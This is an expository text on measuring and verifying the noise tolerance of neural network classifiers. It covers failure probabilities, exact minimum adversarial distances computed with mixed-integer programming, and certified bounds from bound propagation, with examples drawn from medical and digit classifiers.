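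The leukemia classifier is strongly biased toward acute lymphoblastic leukemia, which made up about 70% of its training samples. In almost all the counterexamples, it mistakes acute myeloid leukemia for acute lymphoblastic leukemia, and the reverse error is rare even with large noise. The heart disease classifier makes errors in both directions, though it more often predicts narrowing vessels for a patient without them than the reverse. Its training data was close to balanced, with 55% of patients in the narrowing class.

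Naseer and colleagues consider the imbalance in the training data a likely cause. They suggest that the network learned a boundary that encloses the larger class well and runs closer to the smaller one. This is plausible, but a comparison of two networks that differ in so many other ways is weak evidence for it. A better test would be to retrain the leukemia classifier on equal numbers of both types and see whether errors then occur in both directions.

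The evidence for bias also comes from few patients. The plots show one point per noise vector, and a single patient near the decision boundary can contribute thousands of points. At ±40%, all the leukemia counterexamples come from the eight patients whose classification can change under noise within that bound.

### Sensitivity to single inputs

The same counterexamples can suggest which inputs matter most. With FANNet, Naseer and colleagues found no counterexample with positive noise on the fifth gene, i5, and took this as a sign that the network was insensitive to such noise. FANNet+ then collected many more counterexamples in the same time. On the heart disease classifier, it found between 100 and 2,181 in five minutes, depending on the noise bound, while FANNet had found between 15 and 117. On the leukemia classifier, the larger collection included some counterexamples with positive noise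 on i5, but they were rare.

The first conclusion treated a sample as if it were complete. At ±40% there are about 3.5 billion noise vectors per patient, and a five-minute search can return only a tiny fraction of them. It would have been more reliable to check the claim directly by restricting the noise on i5 to positive values and having the solver search for a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the claim holds for that patient and bound, and if it finds one, the claim is false.

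Even then, a counterexample with positive noise on i5 does not show that this noise helped cause the error. For example, the linear classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ misclassifies the input (3, 2) when x₁ is lowered by 80% and x₂ by 30%, because the score becomes 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. Lowering x₂ raises the score and so favours the correct class, but lowering x₁ reduces the score by more.

Positive noise on i5 may also push most of the fragile patients towards the correct answer, in which case "insensitive" is misleading. A later analysis in Naseer's thesis supports this reading, as i5 was the least sensitive of the five genes to positive noise and the most sensitive to negative noise. Naseer proposes reserving expensive, precise measurements for the sensitive inputs. A laboratory that believed i5 to be insensitive might therefore choose a cheaper, less precise measurement, even though the classifier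 is more sensitive to readings that are too low on i5 than on any other gene.

Naseer and colleagues found no input with such a one-sided pattern in the heart disease classifier. On input i8, which they present as typical, counterexamples contain both positive and negative noise. This may be partly because the plots combine both classes. If raising an attribute makes the network more likely to predict narrowing vessels, positive noise can cause errors for patients without narrowing, and negative noise can cause errors for those with it. The combined plot then shows both signs, even though only one can cause an error for any given patient. In the leukemia data, nearly all the errors come from one class, so a one-sided pattern is easier to see.

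## How likely noise is to cause a failure

A network's noise tolerance depends only on whether any noise vector within the bound causes an error. At ±20% noise, the leukemia classifier fails for three of 32 patients, and this count would be the same whether one noise vector in a million changed a patient's diagnosis or half of them did. But instrument noise is random, so a laboratory may also want to know how often errors will happen.

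### The leukemia classifier in Storm

Naseer studied how likely noise is to make the leukemia classifier fail by replacing nuXmv with Storm, a probabilistic model checker. An ordinary model checker searches for a path to a bad state, whereas a probabilistic one adds up the probabilities of all such paths. If all whole-percentage noise vectors within the bound are equally likely, the result is the share of vectors that leave the classification correct. This share is exact on a finite grid, apart from rounding.

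The probability of correct classification is 1 up to the tolerance of ±11%, because the tolerance is defined as the largest noise range in which no vector on the finite grid fails. Beyond that, the probability falls slowly. Naseer marks a value of 0.98 on a plot that ends at ±20%. If that is the value at ±20%, where only three of the 32 patients can fail, those three fail on about a fifth of their noise vectors on average (0.02 × 32 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.21).

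The whole fall comes from the patients with acute myeloid leukemia, the smaller class in the training data. This is better evidence of class bias than the earlier collections of counterexamples, because the probability accounts for every noise vector, while a five-minute search finds only some of the counterexamples. However, the bias shows up only with percentage noise. When Naseer added absolute noise to the scaled inputs, the curves for the two classes overlapped. Naseer suspects that the classifier tolerates so little absolute noise (less than 0.01) that any difference between the classes disappears.

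### A failure probability worked out by hand

The linear classifier with the score 2x₁ − x₂ has an ℓ∞ tolerance of 4/3 at the input (3, 2). Suppose each coordinate receives noise drawn uniformly from −2 to 2, so the noise bound is 1.5 times the tolerance. With noise values n₁ and n₂, the score becomes 4 + 2n₁ − n₂, and the classifier fails when n₂ is at least 4 + 2n₁. In the square of possible noise vectors, those that cause a failure form a triangle with corners (−2, 0), (−2, 2) and (−1, 2). The triangle has area 1 and the square has area 16, so the probability of failure is 1/16.

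For any noise bound ε between 4/3 and 4, the same calculation gives

share of failures = (3ε − 4)² ÷ (16ε²).

| Noise bound ε | Share of noise vectors that cause a failure |
|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 144 |
| 1.6 | 1 in 64 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 | 1 in 4 |

Failures are very rare just above the tolerance, so random testing tends to overestimate it.

The share of noise values that cause a failure does not always rise with the bound, either. For an input of 100, the earlier one-input classifier with a narrow dip in its score fails only when the noise is between 0.25 and 0.75. With noise drawn evenly from −0.75 to 0.75, a third of the values cause a failure, but from −10 to 10 only 2.5% do. Halving the search interval, which works for tolerances, can therefore miss the largest bound with an acceptable failure rate.

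The probability of failure also depends on the distribution of the noise, most of all when failures are rare. Uniform noise from −1 to 1 never makes the linear classifier fail at (3, 2). Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation makes it fail about once in a thousand times, because it occasionally takes large values. At twice that standard deviation, the failure rates are nearly equal, at 6.2% for uniform noise and 6.1% for Gaussian noise.

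Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to each feature, with a standard deviation equal to a fraction σ of the feature's own. Unlike percentage noise, this doesn't depend on where the feature's unit has its zero. They raise σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and use repeated sampling to estimate the squared error that a network stays below with 95% probability at each step. The curve of this error against σ shows how the network deteriorates as noise increases. It doesn't give a tolerance, because the error is averaged over a whole dataset and can be low even if a few inputs are fragile. For classifiers, the error is also measured on the predicted class probabilities, so it can grow before any classification changes.

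### Why random noise does less harm in high dimensions

Random noise fairly often lands in the corner of the perturbation range that causes an error when a classifier has two inputs, but almost never when it has hundreds. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compare the ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest error with the ℓ2 distance to an error in a random direction. In d dimensions, the distance in a random direction is typically about √d times the distance to the nearest error, provided the boundary between the classes is flat enough.

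For a linear classifier with d input values, the shortest path to the decision boundary is perpendicular to it. A random step of length 1 has d components whose squares add up to 1, so the part of it that points towards the boundary is typically about 1/√d long. A random step therefore typically has to be about √d times as long as the shortest path to reach the boundary. This factor is 28 for a digit image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and 388 for the large image classifier in the verification contest, which has 150,528 input values.

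These factors are only orders of magnitude. In one version of the theorem, for a linear classifier with two classes, the random distance is between 0.31√d and 33√d times the shortest distance, with probability above 70%. For 784 pixels, the lower end is still nearly nine times the shortest distance.

For curved boundaries, the theorem needs a further condition. At each point on the boundary, Fawzi and colleagues consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits on either side of it. The smallest of these balls along the whole boundary must have a radius that is large compared with d times the distance from the input to the boundary. With the constants behind the 0.31 and 33 above, the radius for 784 pixels has to be more than four million times that distance. The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, but a ReLU network's boundary generally consists of flat pieces that meet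 at edges, and no ball can touch an edge from the inside. The evidence for the √d relation in ReLU networks is therefore experimental. Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were very accurate for several deep networks.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball, which includes the ℓ∞ noise common in verification. In ℓ∞, the factor by which random noise must exceed the worst-case perturbation to cause an error depends on a linear classifier's weights. It grows like √d, where d is the number of inputs, if the weights are of similar size, but hardly at all if one weight dominates, because noise on that one input then causes nearly all the change in the classifier's output.

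If a linear classifier adds up 784 pixels with equal weights and the noise bound is twice its ℓ∞ tolerance, the probability of a failure is below 10⁻⁴². This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average. By comparison, the two-input classifier fails on 14% of noise vectors at twice its own tolerance.

The protection shrinks quickly once an attacker has some control over the noise. When Fawzi and colleagues let an attacker choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). An attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times the size of the smallest one that causes a failure, which may still be invisible in an image.

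### Estimating rare failures

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define a violation probability for networks too complicated to analyze by hand. It is the probability that the network fails when the noise follows a chosen distribution. They represent failure with a function s that is zero or more exactly when the network fails. For a classifier, s is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class.

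Plain sampling estimates the probability of failure, q, by running the network on random noise vectors and counting failures. Estimating q to within about 10% takes around 100/q runs, or 100 million runs if q is one in a million. If none of N runs fails, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3/N.

Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, a method from the 1950s that breaks one rare event into a sequence of fairly common ones.

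1. Draw 10,000 noise vectors from the noise law and compute s for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest s, which are closest to failure. The lowest s among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, and multiply the shares that survived each round.

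Estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes six rounds, because 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. In the 1-in-16 example, the first round keeps the 10% of vectors with the lowest scores. These include all the failures, so 62.5% of the vectors in the second round fail, which gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.625 = 1/16. If a network never fails, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops and returns zero once its estimate drops below a preset minimum.

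Splitting helps only if the score falls as vectors get closer to a failure. If the score is flat except for one small spot where it dips below zero, all vectors outside that spot have the same score, and splitting has no advantage over plain sampling.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 can fail and 328 cannot. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172. Plain sampling with ten billion vectors missed the eight whose failures were rarest, and it took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. Both methods returned zero for the other 328, as they had to, because those properties have no counterexamples.

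They then estimated violation probabilities for ℓ∞ noise on image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters. Splitting agreed with plain sampling where failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. They had no independent check for rarer failures, although the estimates stabilized as the number of small random steps increased.

Another experiment followed a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand noise of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). On 50 test images, violations at 0.2 became rarer as well. At 0.3 the network began to get worse after about 20 passes through the training data, which a check at 0.1 alone would have missed.

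### Proofs and confidence levels

Multi-level splitting, like an attack, can prove that a network is not robust but cannot prove that it is. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) does prove limits on failure probabilities, using branch and bound, the combination of bounds and case splitting found in the best verifiers.

In the 1-in-16 example, one can cut the square of noise vectors into four smaller squares and compute the highest and lowest score in each. A square is safe if the score stays positive and fails completely if the score stays at or below zero. Only the remaining, mixed squares need cutting again. After three rounds the original square consists of 64 equal parts, of which two fail completely, four are mixed and the rest are safe. This proves that the failure probability lies between 2/64 and 6/64, and more rounds narrow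 the range around the true 4/64. The number of parts can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

Naseer's QuanDA framework divides each neuron's range of values into five parts and uses sampling to estimate, layer by layer, how likely each part is. Naseer used Hoeffding's inequality to choose enough repetitions to keep the deviation below 0.05 with 87% confidence. This bound applies to individual layers, and Naseer notes that no such bound is available for the network's final output. Naseer tried QuanDA on three safety properties of the aircraft collision networks but did not use it to measure noise tolerance.

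QuanDA may also lose accuracy because it passes on each neuron's distribution separately, without recording how the neurons vary together. Running the whole network on 547 random inputs would give the same accuracy, 0.05 with 87% confidence, for the final output.

PT-LiRPA, the verifier introduced in Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli's *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), certifies with at least 99% confidence that no perturbation within ε causes an error. This does not mean that up to 1% of perturbations cause one. PT-LiRPA takes the range of each neuron's values seen in 350,000 random samples and adds a safety margin, whereas verifiers such as CROWN use wider ranges that are certain to contain all the values. The narrower ranges allow it to certify more noise. Averaged over ten images, the certified ε rose from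 0.036 to 0.056 for one digit classifier and from 0.0024 to 0.0087 for a classifier of small colour photographs.

The 99% figure depends on the safety margin, which assumes the values near a neuron's minimum follow a particular kind of distribution. In high dimensions, random samples may never get near that minimum. If a neuron adds up 784 inputs with equal weights, 350,000 samples typically reach only about a tenth of the way to its true extremes, for the same reason that random noise rarely causes errors. The average margin on six classifiers of digits was about 8% of the lowest sampled value, far too little to close that gap. Marzari and colleagues did find that the method's final bounds on one digit image enclosed the exact range of all ten class scores, but an ε certified this way is still better treated as an estimate of the tolerance than as a proven lower bound.

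### Choosing between a worst case and a probability

If someone may be trying to fool the classifier, worst-case tolerance is the right measure, because an attacker will look for the noise vectors that chance almost never produces. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and add that it can miss sufficiently rare counterexamples.

The worst-case tolerance is also the safer choice if the noise distribution is unknown. Knowing the distribution of the noise on each input separately is not enough to calculate the probability of failure. In the linear example, noise drawn evenly from −2 to 2 on each input causes a failure 1 time in 16 if the two noise values are independent. If drift always shifts both inputs by the same amount, the classifier never fails, and if the shifts are always equal and opposite, it fails 1 time in 6. The tolerance of 4/3 holds in all three cases.

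A failure probability is more useful than a worst-case guarantee when the noise distribution is well known, no attacker chooses the noise and some failures are acceptable. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly have some counterexamples and is probably too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. The acceptable probability depends on how often the network is used. At a million classifications a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about one error a day.

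## The exact distance to the nearest error in digit classifiers

The worst-case tolerance of an input is the distance from the input to the nearest point that the classifier misclassifies, which researchers call the minimum adversarial distortion. In 2017 several groups began computing this distance for networks that classify handwritten digits. This also let them measure how close attacks come to the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

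The digits come from MNIST, a public dataset of 28 × 28 pixel grey-scale images. A classifier for them usually has 784 inputs, each scaled between 0 and 1, and ten classes. Some studies compute the distance to one chosen wrong digit, such as the smallest change that makes the network classify a 7 as a 1. Each image has nine of these targeted distances, and its tolerance is the smallest, so an average over all targets overstates the tolerance.

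*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) runs the verifier Reluplex repeatedly at different noise bounds. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) instead use an optimisation solver to minimise the perturbation directly.

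| | Cheng and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Tjeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 576 (images of 24 × 24 pixels) | 784 | 784 |
| Hidden neurons | 100 or 200 | 24 per layer, under 100 in total | 40 or 60 |
| Result on MNIST | Yes-or-no checks at bounds from 0.025 to 0.1 | Average ℓ∞ distance of 0.038 in the 38 of 90 searches that finished | Exact distances for 100 images, shown in charts |
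| Running time | 0.3 seconds to over an hour per check | Not reported | 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex |

### Doubling and halving

Halving needs a starting range. If nobody knows an upper limit for the tolerance, one can double the noise bound until a check fails and then halve the remaining range. For an image with a tolerance of 0.037 and a first check at 0.01, the search goes as follows.

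| Check | ε | Verdict | What is known about the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | robust | at least 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | robust | at least 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | counterexample | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.03 | robust | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.035 | robust | 0.035 to 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.0375 | counterexample | 0.035 to 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.03625 | robust | 0.03625 to 0.0375 |
| 8 | 0.036875 | robust | 0.036875 to 0.0375 |

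After eight checks the range is narrower than 0.001. An "exact" distance from such a search is exact only to a chosen precision.

Carlini and colleagues skipped the doubling by first running an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had designed and using the size of its counterexample as the upper limit. They then halved the range until it was narrower than 0.001. The attack's average distance over all 90 searches was 0.063 in ℓ∞, and narrowing a range of that width to below 0.001 takes six checks.

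In ℓ1 the average distance was 7.55, which takes thirteen checks. Each check is also harder in ℓ1, because Reluplex must handle the absolute change of every pixel. Carlini and colleagues wrote each absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, which adds 784 ReLUs to a network with fewer than 100. On the ordinary network, 6 of the 90 ℓ1 searches finished, compared with 38 in ℓ∞. A search that runs out of time still gives a range for the distance, but a wider one than a finished search.

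### Minimising the distance directly

Repeated checks duplicate much of the same work. If the network is written as linear constraints, an optimisation solver can instead use a single run to look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need rewriting.

Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then satisfies

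y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), where a is either 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. So a indicates whether the ReLU is active. This kind of problem, with linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers, is called a mixed-integer program.

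For an image x₀ with correct class c and a wrong class t, the program is

minimise ε, subject to |xⱼ − x₀ⱼ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel j, score of t ≥ score of c, and the constraints for the network.

When distance is measured in the ℓ1 norm, each pixel has its own limit on how much it can change, and the solver minimises the sum of these limits. The ℓ2 norm makes the objective quadratic, which requires a different type of solver.

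The earlier one-input classifier with a narrow dip in its score shows how this works. Its score is 0.25 − ReLU(x − 100) + 2·ReLU(x − 100.5) − ReLU(x − 101), and the input is 100. The three ReLUs switch at 100, 100.5 and 101, so there are four cases. Below 100 and above 101, the score is 0.25, so there is no error. Between 100 and 100.5, the score is 100.25 − x, and the nearest error is at 100.25. Between 100.5 and 101, the score is x − 100.75, and the nearest error is at 100.5. The minimum distance is therefore 0.25, and the solver finds it without trying any particular noise bound.

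A larger network has too many cases to list, so the solver first lets each binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. This relaxed problem allows everything the real network can do and more, so its minimum distance can't exceed the true one. The solver then creates two branches, one with a single a fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, and solves both. Once it has a real counterexample at distance 0.040, it can discard every branch whose relaxed distance is 0.040 or more. When no branches remain, the best counterexample found so far is the nearest one.

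### Why each neuron needs tight bounds

The solver can discard branches early only if the bounds l and u keep the relaxed problem close to the real one. When the relaxation lets a take any value from 0 to 1, the output y can rise as high as u(z − l)/(u − l). At z = 0 the real output is 0, but the relaxed output can reach 0.5 if the bounds are −1 and 1, and 5 if they are −10 and 10. Loose bounds thus let the relaxed network misclassify inputs much nearer to the image than any the real network misclassifies. If z can't change sign within its bounds, the ReLU needs no binary variable.

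Many earlier programs used a single constant M for each neuron and assumed its input ranged from −M to M. For a neuron whose input lies between −10 and 1, the assumed range is −10 to 10, which raises the highest relaxed output at z = 0 from 0.91 to 5. This also loosens the bounds for later layers.

Tjeng and colleagues tested how much this matters by checking a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs on its test images at an ℓ∞ noise bound of 0.1. Their full program averaged 3.5 seconds per image. With symmetric ranges it averaged 4,598 seconds, nearly all spent computing bounds. The full program first computes quick bounds, then solves linear programs only for the ReLUs those bounds leave undecided. On a typical image, noise within the 0.1 bound could switch only about 121 ReLUs between on and off.

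A fixed noise bound helps because it limits the inputs each neuron can receive. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the neuron bounds for all possible images instead, the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Direct minimisation starts without a fixed noise bound, because that bound is the quantity being minimised. A counterexample from an attack or a simpler search helps by setting an upper limit, since the nearest error can't be farther away than the counterexample. Cheng and colleagues add such a limit to their program as a constraint.

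### One distance for every possible input

Cheng and colleagues defined a maximum resilience for the whole network rather than for single images. It covers all possible inputs except those on or near the boundary between two classes, which they exclude by requiring the network to give its chosen class a probability at least α times that of any other class. Because of how the network converts scores to probabilities, this is equivalent to requiring the chosen class's score to exceed every other score by at least ln α.

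For the linear classifier, suppose class A leads class B by 2x₁ − x₂. The ℓ1 tolerance is half the lead, so the resilience is (ln α)/2, which is 0 for α = 1, 0.35 for α = 2 and 1.15 for α = 10. The measure now depends on the choice of α instead of the choice of test images.

Resilience is also much harder to compute, because the original input is unknown as well and the program has to include the network twice, once for the original input and once for the perturbed one. Cheng and colleagues report exact resilience values only for small control networks. For a network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden neurons, which steers an agent in a simple game, the computation took less than half a second and gave a resilience of 0.15 at α = 1.1 and 1.27 at α = 1.7. For a traffic controller with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, it took 37 minutes of heavily parallel computation and gave a resilience of 0.81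 at α ≈ 2.3.

These values can exceed the noise tolerance as defined here. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues count a failure only when at least two other classes score at least as high as the correct one. A perturbation smaller than the resilience can therefore change the answer by moving the correct class to second place.

Cheng and colleagues checked single MNIST images at fixed bounds. One image passed at 0.05 and failed at 0.075, so the distance to its nearest error lies between the two. On the network with 200 hidden neurons, two of ten checks remained undecided after an hour with every version of the program. Cheng and colleagues define the size of a perturbation as the sum of all pixel changes, but 0.075 would be a surprisingly small total to cause an error. The bounds may apply to each pixel separately, so they are best not compared with distances from other studies.

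### How far attacks overshoot

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports certified bounds for ordinary and adversarially trained digit classifiers that are 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which an attack finds an error.

The exact distances suggest that loose proofs account for more of the gap between certified lower bounds and attack distances than weak attacks do. In the 38 finished ℓ∞ searches on the ordinary network, the Carlini–Wagner attack's average distance was 0.042, and the exact average was 0.038. The improvement per search averaged about 12%. On networks of similar size, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified lower bound was less than half the exact distance.

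The 12% comes mainly from the nearer errors. The attack's average distance over all 90 searches was 0.063, so its average in the 52 unfinished searches must have been about 0.078, almost twice its average in the finished ones. The attack may overshoot by more or less than 12% at those larger distances.

Individual results also varied a lot, and in many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% below the distance the attack found. Carlini and colleagues explain that the attack follows the slope of the scores to a nearby minimum, which may not be the lowest one. The attack found the nearest error when it started with a small step towards it, but random first steps did not help much. When the attack did badly for one target digit, it often did badly for others on the same image.

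Even a slight overestimate of the distance to the nearest error can inflate measured robust accuracy. If an image has a tolerance of 0.095 and an attack finds only errors beyond 0.106, a test at ε = 0.1 wrongly counts the image as robust. Tjeng and colleagues measured how often this happens with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps along the slope while staying within the noise bound. On a classifier trained for noise of 0.1, PGD produced errors on 4.11% of the test images, while the true figure was 4.38%. On one trained for noise of 0.4, PGD produced errors on 39.22%, while the true figure was 48.98%.

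These percentages include images that the classifiers get wrong without any noise, which make up 26.13% of the total for the second classifier. With those images excluded, PGD missed about 43% of the images on which noise of 0.4 could cause an error. It missed most often when the nearest error was just within the bound. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have its nearest errors just within the bound, so that it would seem robust under attack.

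### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training means attacking the network during training and teaching it the correct answers for the attacked inputs. The network may learn to resist only that attack, while a different one still finds errors close by. For the inputs examined, the exact distance to the nearest error rules out any closer error, whichever attack is used.

Carlini and colleagues trained a second copy of their network by a method from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which uses PGD. Across the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the average ℓ∞ distance to the nearest error rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (They call this a 423% improvement, but an increase by a factor of 4.23 is 323%.) The Carlini–Wagner attack alone gave nearly the same factor, with its average distance rising from 0.042 to 0.18. It overshot the exact distance by similar proportions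 on both networks, so the training had not made errors harder for the attack to find.

The distance fell in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average, so an average can improve while some inputs become more fragile. The comparison covers only ten images and one pair of small networks, so the factor of 4.2 may not hold for other classifiers.

Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches on the adversarially trained network, more than twice as many as on the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues wondered whether the adversarially trained network relied less on its ReLUs switching, but they found no significant difference in how many switched between an image and its counterexample. They may have measured the wrong quantity, because a verifier has to deal with every ReLU that could switch anywhere within the bound.

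### How large a network can be

Computing the exact distance is still practical only for small networks. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that Reluplex could take a few hours for one input on a network with only 300 hidden neurons and five inputs. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times for their comparison from that paper, so differences in hardware may have affected the result, though hardly by a factor of 100.

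*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) improves the encoding of the ReLUs and solves more problems in less time, but it could minimise the ℓ1 distance only on its smaller MNIST networks, such as one with two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

Checks at a fixed noise bound can handle far larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues checked a classifier of small colour photographs with 107,496 ReLUs, and the check timed out on only 0.31% of the images. The classifier had been trained to make proofs easy, and on average only 1,906 of its ReLUs could switch. It also misclassified 73% of the test images without any noise. The number of ReLUs that can switch predicts running time better than network size does. Of two networks for classifying digits with 4,804 ReLUs each, one had about 121 that could switch and took 3.5 seconds per image to check,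 while the other had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

Simplifying a network can also make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in one layer and 25% in the next to zero. The share of images for which verification timed out fell from 16% to 3%, while the error rate without noise rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The proofs apply only to the simplified network, so it has to replace the original in use.

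Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, built the minimisation into an existing verifier, Marabou. An ordinary check stops at the first counterexample, and the next check, at a smaller bound, repeats many of the same ReLU cases. MarabouOpt instead continues the same search with the counterexample's distance as a limit, skipping every branch that can't contain a nearer error. It was faster than repeated halving with Marabou, and faster than the program by Tjeng and colleagues on some problems but slower on others.

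In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) study larger but simpler networks than earlier work did, with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and hidden neurons that are either on or off. They trained nine such digit classifiers with 200 to 1,100 hidden neurons and examined ten images on each.

Kim and Luedtke use doubling and halving to choose test cases for comparing solvers. It is usually easy to prove that no counterexample exists far below the tolerance and to find one far above it, so the hard cases lie in between. They start at an ℓ1 bound of 1 and make six checks of up to an hour each. If an image passes at 1, 2 and 4 and fails at 8, the last two checks narrow the range containing its tolerance to a width of 1.

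The search also lowers the bound when a check runs out of time, so its upper limit need not come from a counterexample. The largest bound that passes is therefore a certified radius and may be well below the true tolerance. For the network with 1,100 hidden neurons, the average radius on the same images was 0.64 with an older method and 3.88 with the paper's best method. The best method first proves which neurons can't switch, then which pairs of neuron states can't occur together. Across all nine networks, its average radius ranged from 3.88 to 7.35.

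In these studies, the ordinary ReLU digit classifiers whose distances were computed exactly have at most about 100 hidden neurons. The binarized networks are up to eleven times as large, but many of their distances are only lower bounds. Researchers still treat the problem as hard for solvers. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses the minimum ℓ1 distance as a test problem for a system in which a language model rewrites mixed-integer programs so that solvers finish sooner.

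## Certified lower bounds for transformers and other larger networks

For networks much larger than these digit classifiers, verifiers usually provide only a certified radius, a noise level up to which they can prove robustness. The true tolerance may be far higher. The gap depends on how the verifier bounds the network's output. Bounding the output is especially difficult for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

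### Bounding the score layer by layer

Bound propagation starts from the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer, through to the output. Its simplest form, interval arithmetic, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron.

Consider a classifier with one input x that is correct as long as the score

1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)

is positive. The score is 1 for negative x and 1 − x for positive x, so the tolerance at x = 0 is 1. With noise of up to ε, interval arithmetic places ReLU(x) between 0 and ε and ReLU(2x) between 0 and 2ε. Its lower bound on the score is 1 + 0 − 2ε, which is positive only for ε below 0.5. To reach that bound, x would have to be at most 0 in the first ReLU and equal to ε in the second, which is impossible.

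Linear bounds keep track of the shared x. Verifiers of the CROWN family enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and trace both lines back to the network's input. If a ReLU's input z ranges from −2ε to 2ε, the upper line is (z + 2ε)/2, which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. With the lower line for ReLU(x) and the upper line for ReLU(2x), the example becomes

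score ≥ 1 + αx − (x + ε).

The right-hand side is lowest at x = ε, where it equals 1 − (2 − α)ε. The method therefore certifies every ε below 1/(2 − α). This limit rises from 0.5, no better than interval arithmetic, to the full tolerance of 1 as the slope α increases from 0 to 1. CROWN sets the slope by a fixed rule, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to improve the final bound.

For a network with many inputs, the final bound is a linear function of all of them. Its lowest value under ℓ∞ noise is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, just as for a linear classifier.

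Linear bounds can't always prove a network's full tolerance. Bollig's network with three ReLUs, whose output is the larger of its two inputs, keeps its class at (1.5, 1.5) as long as the output stays below 2.5. The output can rise to 1.5 + ε, so the tolerance is 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5 + 3ε, and linear bounds give 1.5 + 2ε. Changing α doesn't help, because the calculation uses only the upper line of the one ReLU that can switch. Splitting that ReLU into its two cases gives the exact tolerance.

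| Method | Radius for 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) | Radius for Bollig's network |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear bounds with splitting | 1 | 1 |
| True tolerance | 1 | 1 |

The two networks have the same tolerance, yet linear bounds certify twice as much noise for the first as for the second.

Branch-and-bound verifiers usually split on ReLUs, but *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits on the noise. It covers changes of any size to a limited number of pixels. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from an image of 784, but a linear bound covers them all at once by subtracting the five largest drops that single pixels can cause. If the result is too loose, the verifier divides the choices into groups, for example by fixing one of the changed pixels, and bounds each group separately. With five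 changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier verifier. On convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%.

### Products inside a transformer

A transformer represents a sentence as a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Its attention layers combine information from different words. For every word, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of weighted sums of the entries in that word's vector. It then multiplies the query of one word by the key of another, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer's output for a word is the weighted average of the values.

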